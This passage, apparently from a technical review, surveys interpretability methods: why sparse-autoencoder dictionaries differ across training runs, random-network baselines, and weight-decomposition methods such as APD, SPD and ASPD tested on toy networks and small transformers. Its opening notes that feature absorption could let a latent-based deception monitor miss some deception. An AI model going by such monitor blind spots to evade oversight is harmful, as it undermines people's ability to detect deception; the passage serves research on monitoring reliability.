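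Absorption is a problem for monitoring because a "deception" latent could look reliable in every example where it is active and still miss a kind of deception that has its own latent. In one benchmark, increasing a dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design except the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested sets of latents. Each set must reconstruct the activations by itself, so the smallest set has to remain general. The training imposes this hierarchy, so finding it in the latents doesn't show that the model has one. Using a small dictionary isn't a simple solution either, because a dictionary with too few latents tends to merge features that often occur together.

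### Different dictionaries from the same data

If a dictionary listed a model's own features, training the dictionary again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights.

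The latents of a dictionary have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two dictionaries to make their average similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and its cosine similarity with that partner (the dot product of the two directions, each scaled to length one) was at least 0.7 in both. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but only 42% of the latents qualified. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the others. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

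Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So the latents missing from any one dictionary are not all noise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. Proving that a model has no feature for lying, for example, would require a complete list.

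How much the dictionaries disagree depends on the method. Autoencoders trained with the original sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with dictionary size. Shi and colleagues report that another group found a close match in a second dictionary for 94% of latents. Those dictionaries had only 3,072 latents, and the group compared only decoder directions and let several latents share one match.

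Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more substantial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns.

The unstable latents also lay in subspaces that did reappear across training runs. For example, if a model keeps some information in a plane, one dictionary might describe the plane with two perpendicular latents, and another with a perpendicular pair rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its partner, so neither counts as shared, but both pairs describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data where they knew the correct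 subspace. If real dictionaries behave this way, an explanation of one unstable latent may depend on the training run, while an explanation of the whole plane could hold for every run.

The latents a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on less data with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less than the full amount of data, so a dictionary can reconstruct well while its latents are still changing. The paper proves that more data eventually produces matching latents, provided that a unique best dictionary exists and training finds it. Paulo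 and Belrose argue that the loss has many local optima, so training may not find the best dictionary.

### The random-transformer baseline

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether readable latents are evidence that training put readable features into the model. The researchers trained dictionaries on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers.

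A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the latent was active. Scores for random and trained transformers were often similar, especially in the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control that replaced each token's input to a trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word had no consistent representation.

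Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control with shuffled weights and reached a more favourable conclusion. Many latents of the shuffled model responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the rest. The two results do not conflict, because Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random models when the models were small. They also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew with depth in trained models, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models.

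A plausible explanation is that words are sparse and a random network preserves much of this structure. A latent for one word is easy to describe, so it scores well even in a model that has learned nothing. A high score therefore does not establish that a latent reflects a learned computation, though Heap and colleagues say that some latents of trained models clearly reflect learning.

Random dictionaries are another control. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, who left the language model intact but froze half of the autoencoder at its random starting values, or let its decoder directions move only slightly. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They were also nearly as good at identifying a concept with a single latent.

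Tests with a known answer show more clearly what training adds. In models trained on chess games, latents reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for latents from a random model. When researchers edited a few latents to control which of two names GPT-2 small chose, a dictionary with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones.

### Results on practical tasks

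Dictionaries have often done worse than simpler methods when the user already knows which concept to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tried to predict properties of text from activations in four situations where a ready-made list of features might help: when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, or when conditions changed after training. According to Shi and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better on average in all four.

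Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods for steering, which means changing activations to bring a chosen concept into a model's answers. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the text was fluent and whether it still followed the instructions.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Learning a small change to the activations | 0.543 |
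| Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Raising a dictionary latent | 0.165 |

Steering was weak partly because the researchers relied on automatic labels to choose latents. In a later study, choosing them with labelled examples gave much better results, close to those of a standard fine-tuning method, though prompting still worked better.

Defenders can also reply that dictionaries are meant for finding concepts nobody thought to name. The clearest example in the survey by Shi and colleagues comes from Marks and colleagues, who trained a classifier to predict people's professions from text, using data in which gender always predicted profession. They found the 67 latents that most influenced the classifier, and a person read them and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24.4%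 to 76.0%, while removing 55 latents at random left it unchanged. The person needed no data that separated gender from profession, but did have to know what counted as irrelevant.

Both kinds of result can be true. Labelled examples are usually a better starting point than a dictionary for detecting a known concept. The comparison with logistic regression is less relevant when the problem is an unknown shortcut, because nobody has labels for the shortcut.

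### Curved features and groups of latents

Two coordinates can locate any point on a circle, such as the one the days of the week may form in a language model. A feature dictionary may instead learn many latents, each covering a short arc of the circle.

Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B. For several families of concepts, a small group of latents did not capture the whole shape that the family forms in the model's activations. The explained variance kept rising as they added latents, well past the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Among the latents for years, some responded to a decade and others to the last digit. Someone who described only one of these latents would learn about some of the years but not how the model arranges them all.

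Researchers have not settled whether the circles are features in their own right. Compressing twelve related one-dimensional features, one for each month, can also produce a circle. GPT-2 small has a neat circle for days of the week but answered only 8 of 49 questions about them correctly, so having a circle does not show that a model uses it. The evidence of use is stronger for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Copying only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer.

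If a dictionary splits larger structures into separate latents, researchers need a way to regroup them. One method groups latents with similar decoder directions, and another groups latents that are often active together. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping by joint activity separated colours, days and temperatures where grouping by direction failed.

Such groups resemble modules, but latents can be active together just because of the text. A latent for Python code and one for indentation will often be active together because Python programs are indented, even if the network computes them with entirely separate weights. Measuring the same latents on poems might put them in different groups, even though the network's weights hadn't changed.

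In the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues, some latents are clearly connected through the text the model writes. One latent raises the probability of a token, and when the model writes that token, another latent becomes active and raises the probability of the next. The researchers compare these groups of latents to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. They add that the model learned each latent for predicting real text, not for working with the others, and that patterns in that text link them.

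The dictionary can also create dependence between latents. A TopK autoencoder allows only k latents to be active at once, so one can become active only if another becomes inactive. This rule may produce a statistical link between two latents, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading such links as direct relationships.

Groups based only on joint activity are therefore best understood as groupings of the data as the network represents it. For a group to count as a module of the network, its latents should also depend on shared weights or fail together. One test is to find inputs on which only some of the latents are active and check whether ablating the same weights still disables them. Groups based on similar decoder directions reflect the network somewhat more closely, since later layers will treat similar directions alike, but they still don't show which weights produced those directions.

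### Dictionaries in late 2026

Recent surveys present dictionaries as tools for exploration whose findings need separate confirmation. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat a dictionary as one of several possible approximate decompositions, and to report how many latents are dead, duplicated or unstable. They recommend testing a claim about a particular latent by checking whether removing it removes the concept, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. They suggest considering supervised methods for concepts chosen in advance, and prefer transcoders to autoencoders for feed-forward layers.

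Dictionaries remain difficult to compare. In an audit described by Shi and colleagues, only 7 of 34 versions of the standard tests could distinguish between designs more reliably than chance. On a test meant to measure how well a dictionary isolates a misleading cue, a perfect answer, made from the true features of artificial data and their exact strengths, ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. Shi and colleagues also note that several of the most ambitious results, including the attribution graphs above, come from companies' own reports on models that outsiders cannot inspect.

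Some researchers are now changing the language model to suit the dictionary. In work described by Barez and colleagues, they fine-tune a model together with its autoencoder while keeping the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular. Because the directions overlap little, each activation has only one description in terms of the latents, which removes much of the ambiguity that makes results differ between training runs. As with networks trained to be modular, the explanation applies to the altered model, and researchers would still have to show that the original worked the same way.

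## Splitting the weights of toy networks into components

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations. It searches for modules that can run across neurons, attention heads and layers.

Unlike the masks of Csordás and colleagues, a parameter decomposition doesn't require naming a task beforehand, and it can divide one weight among several modules. For example, a weight of 0.5 might be the sum of 0.8 from one module and −0.3 from another.

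### What the components must satisfy

All of a network's weights can be written as one long list. A parameter component is another list of the same length. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They expect one component to implement this fact, even if many neurons in several layers take part. Subtracting that component from the weights should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

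They set three requirements:

- **Faithfulness.** The components sum to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** On any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity.** Each component involves few layers and has a low rank in each weight matrix. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, and a matrix of rank ten is a sum of ten such matrices.

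The components that an input doesn't need must also be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. Without this condition, a meaningless decomposition could meet the other requirements. Suppose someone trains a separate expert network for each task and uses the experts' weights as components, then adds a final component equal to the original weights minus all the experts. The components sum to the original weights, and one expert is enough for any input, yet the experts may work differently from the original network. Requiring partial removal rules out this decomposition, because half of the final component would interfere with whichever expert was running.

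Minimality and simplicity both come from the idea of a shortest description. Describing a component that an input uses takes log₂ C bits to identify it among C components, plus α bits for each unit of its rank. If C is 1,024 and α is 16, two rank-one pieces that an input uses together take 2 × (10 + 16) = 52 bits as separate components and 10 + 32 = 42 bits as one. An input that needs only one of them takes 26 bits if they are separate and 42 if they are merged. Merging shortens the average description only if more than about 62% of the inputs that need either piece need both.

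### Splitting a matrix that holds three features

The earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in two neurons extends to a complete small network. The columns of a matrix W are the three directions w1, w2 and w3. W compresses three inputs into two numbers, its transpose Wᵀ expands them back to three, and the output is ReLU(WᵀW x). If e1 is the input (1, 0, 0), and e2 and e3 are defined likewise, then W = w1e1ᵀ + w2e2ᵀ + w3e3ᵀ. Each of these three rank-one pieces reads one input and writes that input's direction.

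| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.87, −0.87 |
| w1 e1ᵀ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| w2 e2ᵀ | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0.87, 0 |
| w3 e3ᵀ | 0, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0, −0.87 |

On the input e1, the values before the ReLU are (1, −0.5, −0.5), so the output is (1, 0, 0). If we keep only a fraction r2 of the piece for feature 2 and a fraction r3 of the piece for feature 3, in both W and Wᵀ, the values before the ReLU become (1, −0.5 r2, −0.5 r3). The output is still (1, 0, 0) for any r2 and r3 between 0 and 1. Only the piece for feature 1 affects the output on this input, and keeping a fraction r1 of it changes the first output to r1².

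Because of interference, a piece can be necessary for reproducing the network's output even when its only effect is an error. On the input (1, 0.5, 0), the output is (0.75, 0, 0), as in the earlier table. Removing the piece for feature 2 would change the output to (1, 0, 0).

Singular value decomposition can't find the three pieces, because it never returns more pieces than the rank of the matrix, which is two. One valid answer splits W into its rows. The top row mixes all three features and the bottom row mixes features 2 and 3. The two singular values are equal, so the method could also return a rotated pair, and in most such pairs both pieces mix all three features. With the rows as pieces, computing the correct output for the input e2 requires both, since the bottom row alone gives 0.75 instead of 1.

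### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The method that Braun and colleagues introduced to find such pieces is Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It starts from a trained network, which stays fixed, and a set of components with random values. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs.
2. Estimate how much each component matters for each input. The gradient gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. Multiplying it by the component, entry by entry, and adding up the products estimates how far that output would move if the component were removed. The component's attribution is the square root of the average squared estimate over all outputs.
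3. Select the components with the largest attributions. The selection, called batch top-k, sets a total for the whole batch, so an input with several features can use more components than one with a single feature.
4. For each input, add up its selected components and run the network a second time with only these weights.
5. Adjust the components to reduce three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all components. The minimality loss is the difference between the outputs of the two runs. The simplicity loss adds up the singular values of the selected components, each raised to a power below one, which pushes components towards low rank.

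Matching outputs may not be enough, because different weights can compute the same outputs in different ways. So in some experiments the researchers also trained the second run to match some of the original's hidden activations. They did not split the biases, which they treated as a component that is always active.

The gradient is only a first-order estimate. In the three-feature network, removing the piece for feature 1 lowers the output for e1 from 1 to 0, but the gradient predicts a drop of 2 because the piece appears in both W and Wᵀ. The ranking is still correct here, since the other two pieces have an attribution of zero on this input. In a larger network, a poor estimate could lead the method to select the wrong components and train them for a function they do not perform.

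APD also takes a lot of memory. Each component can be as large as the whole network, so a thousand components could take a thousand times the memory. And the researcher has to choose k, the average number of components per input, which nobody would know in advance for a realistic network.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) keeps the aims of APD but replaces most of its method. The new method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents of the form u vᵀ, where v is the direction the subcomponent reads from and u is the direction it writes to. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank, as the three-feature example requires.

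Each subcomponent has a causal importance between 0 and 1, which measures how much of it the network needs on a given input. An importance of 0.95 means that removing up to 5% of the subcomponent should not change the network's output. Measuring importance for every combination of subcomponents would take far too long, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict it. The small network's only input is the dot product of v with the activations entering the matrix.

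If the predicted importance is g, SPD picks a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) r.

A subcomponent with g = 1 stays at full strength, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and complete. Training draws new random numbers at every step and minimizes four losses:

- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents;
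- the difference between the original output and the output with every matrix partly ablated in this way;
- the same difference with only one matrix ablated at a time, which gives a less noisy signal;
- a penalty on the importances, which pushes as many as possible towards zero.

In the three-feature network, e1 should give importances of 1, 0 and 0. If the small network for feature 1 predicted 0.4 instead of 1, the multiplier would sometimes be 0.7. Because the multiplier applies in both W and Wᵀ, the output would then fall from 1 to 0.49, and the resulting loss would push the prediction up. If the small network for feature 2 predicted 0.4 instead of 0, no output would change, and the penalty would push the prediction down.

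This design removes several of APD's problems. The researcher no longer has to choose k or estimate importance from gradients, but still has to set the strength of the importance penalty. The design also uses less memory. For one of the toy networks below, which has 100,000 weights to decompose, APD used 130 components, or 13 million numbers if each component can have full rank. SPD used 100 subcomponents for each of two matrices, with 1,050 numbers per subcomponent, or 210,000 in all, plus the small importance networks.

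SPD also avoids shrinkage, which affects APD's components as it does an autoencoder's latents. APD's components shrink because its simplicity loss penalizes the size of their singular values, while SPD penalizes the importances instead.

With random ablation, the chance that ten particular unneeded subcomponents all fall below a tenth of their strength at once is one in ten billion, so training will almost never test that combination. SPD's successor, VPD, adds adversarial ablations, which are chosen to do the most damage.

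SPD also splits a module into several subcomponents if the module has a rank above one or spans several matrices, and someone then has to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues could group them by inspection because they knew roughly what their toy networks should contain.

### Results on toy networks

Researchers developed both methods on networks small enough that they could say beforehand what the correct pieces should be. The simplest are the compression networks from *Toy Models of Superposition*, with five features in two dimensions or 40 features in ten. They work like the three-feature example, with a bias added, so each column of W should become one piece. In the table, direction is the average cosine similarity between a column and its best match among the pieces, and length is the average ratio of their lengths. A perfect decomposition would score 1 on both.

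| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions, but its components were 7% to 11% too short. It was also brittle on the smallest network, where Braun and colleagues had to compute attributions from the components instead of the original weights. This change did not help elsewhere. They suspect that strong interference between features in two dimensions caused the brittleness.

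The extra identity matrix in the last two rows sits between compression and expansion and passes the activations through unchanged. It is there to test whether parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. Weight components have less freedom to split than a transcoder's latents, because they must sum to the identity matrix. SPD could use up to 20 subcomponents for each matrix of the smaller network, and it used five for W and two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can sum to it. This supports the argument in the case of a linear layer whose whole output matters on almost every input, but it doesn't show how the method would divide a nonlinear layer of a large network.

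A harder test is the "compressed computation" network, which takes 100 inputs, each usually zero, and should return x + ReLU(x) for each. It has only 50 neurons to compute these 100 functions. A fixed random matrix first maps the inputs to a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. The network's only feed-forward layer reads from this stream and adds its output back to the stream.

APD found components that each handle one input and use nearly the same neurons as the original network does for that input. The researchers tested these components by removing half of them at random. The output hardly changed if the components for the active inputs remained, but the error rose sharply if they were removed. Some components also partly handled a second input, so removing them caused errors whenever that input was active.

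Each input is active 1% of the time, so the natural average is one component per example, or k = 1. With k = 1, some batches had more active inputs than components, and more components learned to handle two inputs fully. With k = 1.28, nearly every batch had more components than active inputs, but APD spread the computation for some inputs over several components.

SPD divided the layer's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per input, with less shrinkage than APD. APD had split the output matrix into 100 parts matching the inputs, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input and so formed a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues consider SPD's result correct and attribute APD's to a poor choice of k.

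Their own experiments make this less certain. With a stronger importance penalty, SPD also split the output matrix into about one piece per input. Those runs reproduced the network's output badly, which is a reason to reject them, but the researchers write that they did not know at first which answer was correct. So neither method could be checked against an established answer for this matrix.

Both papers also tested networks with more than one layer of neurons. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, APD found components that crossed the layers, but more of them handled two inputs than in the single-layer network. Restricting every component to rank one in each layer almost fixed this. SPD handled two layers and also three layers with 51 neurons for 102 inputs, a depth at which APD struggled. SPD's results for these deeper networks depended on the random starting values. In the two-layer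 network, its pieces also relied on most neurons slightly more than the original network did, and the researchers could not explain why.

APD did worst on a network whose weights the researchers wrote by hand. The network computed four wavy functions, each with its own ten neurons and its own control input to switch it on. The correct division was obvious, since no two functions shared a neuron. APD came close to it only with very exact settings, and the published example is the best of many runs. Even in that run, some components contained weights that the network lacks, and others were missing weights that had ended up in other components. This is possibly because the simplicity loss discourages components from having only a few weights in a layer, and so does not treat all layers neutrally.

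### Whether the compressed-computation network uses superposition

Braun and colleagues intended their compressed-computation network to show that parameter decomposition can separate computations that share neurons. A network computes in superposition if it evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which depends on few of them being needed at once. They suspected that their network might be doing something subtly different, so they called it "compressed computation". *Compressed Computation* (2025), which examines a different task for small networks, also distinguishes compressed computation from computation in superposition, and suggests that the tasks in the APD paper may have been too simple for interesting circuits to form.

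The main evidence for superposition was the network's low error. With 50 neurons, a network without superposition could compute 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignore the rest. For an active input drawn evenly from −1 to 1, ignoring the ReLU costs an average squared error of

½ ∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/6 ≈ 0.167.

Half the functions have this error and half have none, so the average is 0.083. The trained network did better than that.

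*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the residual stream. The random directions that carry the 100 inputs are not exactly perpendicular, so a little of every input leaks into the outputs for the others. The feed-forward layer can lower the error by cancelling some of these leaks, which is a separate task from computing 100 ReLU functions. The researchers rewrote the network as a single layer trained to produce ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the corrections for the leaks.

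This let them change M without changing the ReLU functions. When they set M to zero, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. As they increased the size of a random M from zero, the error fell steadily and then rose again. In a network trained with leaks, the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions in which M is strongest. When they continued training that network without the leaks, it immediately returned to the simple solution.

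These experiments are strong evidence against superposition, although Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the trained network works. Weights they constructed from M alone reproduced the general pattern of errors but not the lowest values.

Their result weakens the assumption that the network has one mechanism for the ReLU of each input. The pieces found by APD or SPD still match the network's own weights, but calling them correct relied on that assumption. If much of what the layer learned is a correction for leaks, a good decomposition might have to show that correction too.

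Heimersheim, who co-wrote both the APD paper and the critique, has since helped find a version of the network that does seem to compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square.

Using the fourth power of the error instead of the square can change which compromise is best. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half of its outputs and none on the others, while another has an error of 0.75 on all of them. Their mean squared errors are 0.5 and 0.56, which favours the network that does only half its task. Their mean fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.32, which favours the network that spreads its error across all outputs.

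The network still learned 50 functions and ignored 50 with the squared loss, but with the fourth power it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the solution that ignores half. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. Through the output weights, the set of active neurons determines which input's output is strongest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto the neurons of another input with a set of equal size, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input.

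They also described the network with three numbers and a list of which neurons belong to which input. A network rebuilt from this description had a loss only 1.13 times that of the original. They plan to use the original network to test whether APD and SPD can recover a mechanism that is already understood in detail.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) also looks for directions in parameter space, but doesn't require them to sum to the weights. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) reasoned that if an input uses only part of a network, the network's output on that input should be sensitive to only a few directions of change in the weights.

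L3D pairs each input with another chosen at random and measures how much the network's two outputs differ. It then calculates the gradient of this difference with respect to all the weights. The gradient has one number per weight and shows how changing the weights would move the first output towards or away from the second. L3D learns a dictionary of directions from many such gradients, much as a TopK autoencoder does from activations, except that it selects the largest entries across a whole batch. The directions have a low rank, which reduces the computation needed.

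On the network with five features in two dimensions, L3D found five directions, each nearly parallel to one feature's weights. The rebuilt gradients had an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues link to interference when several features are active at once. Changing the network's weights along one of these directions mainly affected the output for the matching feature, and a large enough change switched that output off.

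They also report nearly perfect recovery on harder toy networks, including ones whose circuits share weights, and preliminary results on a transformer and a convolutional network. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the weights. If the network's output is strongly nonlinear in its weights, a direction that looks right locally may not show how to remove a computation altogether. SPD tests removal directly. L3D's directions also don't have to sum to the network's weights, so the method doesn't measure how much of the network they leave out.

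### From toy networks to small transformers

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to text in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In a transformer, a weight's importance can depend on a word's position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more than the first for understanding "manager". SPD's small importance networks process one position at a time and could give both the same score, so Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer to supply information from other positions.

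They tried this on a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no feed-forward layers. In its task, a special token appears once at a random place in a sequence and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed its first appearance. In the known solution, the first layer's head adds information about the special token to the position right after it. At the final position, the second layer's head uses that information to find the token that followed the special one and copy it. A head that does this copying is called an induction head.

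An attention head's query and key matrices determine which position it attends to, and its value matrix determines what it copies. SPD needed only one subcomponent each for five of the model's six matrices, and these were active almost only at the positions the solution requires. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time, presumably because the head has to copy any of 128 possible tokens without confusing them. This decomposition was smaller than one obtained by repeatedly removing the weakest singular vectors.

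The copy's attention pattern differed clearly from the original's in the first layer, with a divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. This may be harmless, because the task depends on the first layer's attention at only one position, but it shows that matching the final output does not fully determine the internal behaviour.

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2-small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, the decomposition can write a new shortcut into parts of the network that neither sentence needs, such as adding the word "golf" directly in the last layer, and then mark everything else as unimportant. To prevent this, the researchers replaced a random selection of layers at each step and kept the original weights in the others. A shortcut then fails whenever its layer keeps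 the original weights.

The result had 96 active subcomponents, which the researchers describe as a 99% reduction in size. Much of that reduction must come from the data, since two short sentences require little of what the model can do. Three subcomponents in the first feed-forward layer are more informative. Two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only on "Woods". When the researchers suppressed these directions in the original GPT-2-small, the probability of the correct sport fell substantially. The effect on a set of about 100 other facts was much smaller. For Bryant, they had to suppress both directions, one for his first name and one for his last, to get the full effect.

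They suggest that the model may store these facts in the first feed-forward layer, earlier than previous research had proposed. As evidence, they removed the whole layer in which editing the basketball fact works best and found that the model could still produce the fact. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model might store the fact in more than one place. Removing the whole first feed-forward layer isn't a useful test either, because it ruins the model.

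One of the suppressed directions could also have a more general role, such as helping the model recognize "Woods" as the golfer. Suppressing it would then stop the model from naming his sport even if a later layer stores that fact. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, but that prompt requires it to produce the name, not recognize it. Asking the edited model for other facts about Woods, such as his nationality, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

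## Weight components tied to dictionary features

The components found by decomposing a network's weights have no labels. Dictionary latents, found by decomposing its activations, are readable but don't show which weights create or use them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) presents Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), a method that learns weight components and latents together and gives each component its own latent.

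One reason to tie weight components to dictionary features is that a matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and the matrix alone doesn't show which split matches the model's mechanisms. Another is that a matrix can be several layers before the model's output. SPD and its successor VPD, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies to a four-layer language model, learn mainly from how removing components changes that output. Cao and colleagues argue that activations provide a more direct signal at the matrix itself, and that deeper models need such a signal.

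### Features read and features written

Researchers can describe a component u vᵀ by the features along its read direction v and its write direction u. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, ASPD found a component of the first feed-forward matrix that reads features for news organizations and is active in text about NBC, ABC and Fox. Its strongest partner in the second feed-forward matrix is active in news-related text more generally and writes to features for news, papers and tabloids.

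Cao and colleagues define a component's write effect on a feature as how much the feature's activation changes when the component is removed. The read effect is how much the use of the component changes when the feature is removed. Ideally, each component would have large effects for only a few features, but training for this directly would mean testing every pair of component and feature. With 24,576 features and as many components, that is about 604 million pairs at each training step.

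ASPD instead assigns each component one latent in advance and trains them together:

1. Run the model and record, for each token, the matrix's input x, its output y = Wx, and the residual stream r just before or after it.
2. Encode r as a sparse code s, keeping 32 entries per token on average.
3. Rebuild r from s with a decoder. The error is the activation loss, which makes the entries of s work as the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.
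4. Use the same code as a set of switches. The gate g_c is 1 if s_c is above zero, and 0 otherwise.
5. Predict the matrix's output from the components whose gates are open: ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c. The squared difference between y and ŷ is the internal loss.
6. Adjust the encoder, the decoder and all the directions u_c and v_c to reduce the two losses together. A small extra term revives dead latents.

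Suppose a component has v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), and the input is x = (0.5, 3). If the component's latent is active, the component adds 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1) to the output, where 0.5 is how far x extends along v. If the latent is inactive, the component adds nothing, whatever x is.

If the encoder takes x as input and each v_c equals the matching encoder direction, the method needs no activation loss and becomes a transcoder for a single matrix. Cao and colleagues therefore count transcoders as a form of parameter decomposition and use one as a baseline.

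### Components that need not sum to the weights

ASPD drops two of SPD's requirements: that the components sum to the original weights, and that any combination of unneeded components can be removed.

Deleting one component can break behavior that depends on another, even when the gated components predict the matrix's output perfectly. Suppose a matrix has a single weight of 1, so its output always equals its input. The dictionary has one latent for text about cats and another for text about dogs, and each has a component equal to 1. Only one gate is open on either kind of text, so the prediction is perfect, but the components sum to 2. Subtracting the "cat" component from the actual matrix leaves a weight of 0 regardless of which gate is open, so the matrix stops working on text about dogs too. SPD would reject this pair because the components have to sum to 1.

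Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements because they did more harm than good in tests on other methods. On Qwen-3-8B, requiring the transcoder's components to sum to the weights lowered its interpretability score from 0.60 to 0.36. Random ablation lowered it to 0.22, barely above the 0.2 expected from guessing. The effects on VPD were mixed. Nobody tried either requirement with ASPD itself, which the researchers say would take considerable work. They still believe training with ablations is useful, partly because it discourages feature splitting.

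### Results on three language models

The main experiments decomposed one matrix in each of three models: a feed-forward input matrix in GPT-2 small, a feed-forward output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Each method was trained on two billion tokens, with 24,576 components for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for each of the other two models.

For the intruder score, the researchers gave a language model four passages on which one component was active and one passage from another component, and asked it to identify the odd one out. For the editing test, they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, chose one of its latents as a target, and deleted the components that seemed to affect it most. They then divided the target's share of the total change in latents by its share when they deleted randomly chosen components, so a ratio of 1 means the edit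 was no better than a random one.

| Method | Intruder: GPT-2 | Intruder: Gemma | Intruder: Qwen | Editing: GPT-2 | Editing: Gemma | Editing: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with internal loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

ASPD clearly beats VPD, but the transcoder often does about as well as ASPD. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using a sparse code, as dictionaries do, rather than from also rebuilding the residual stream. The internal loss alone can't explain the improvement, since adding it to VPD helped only a little.

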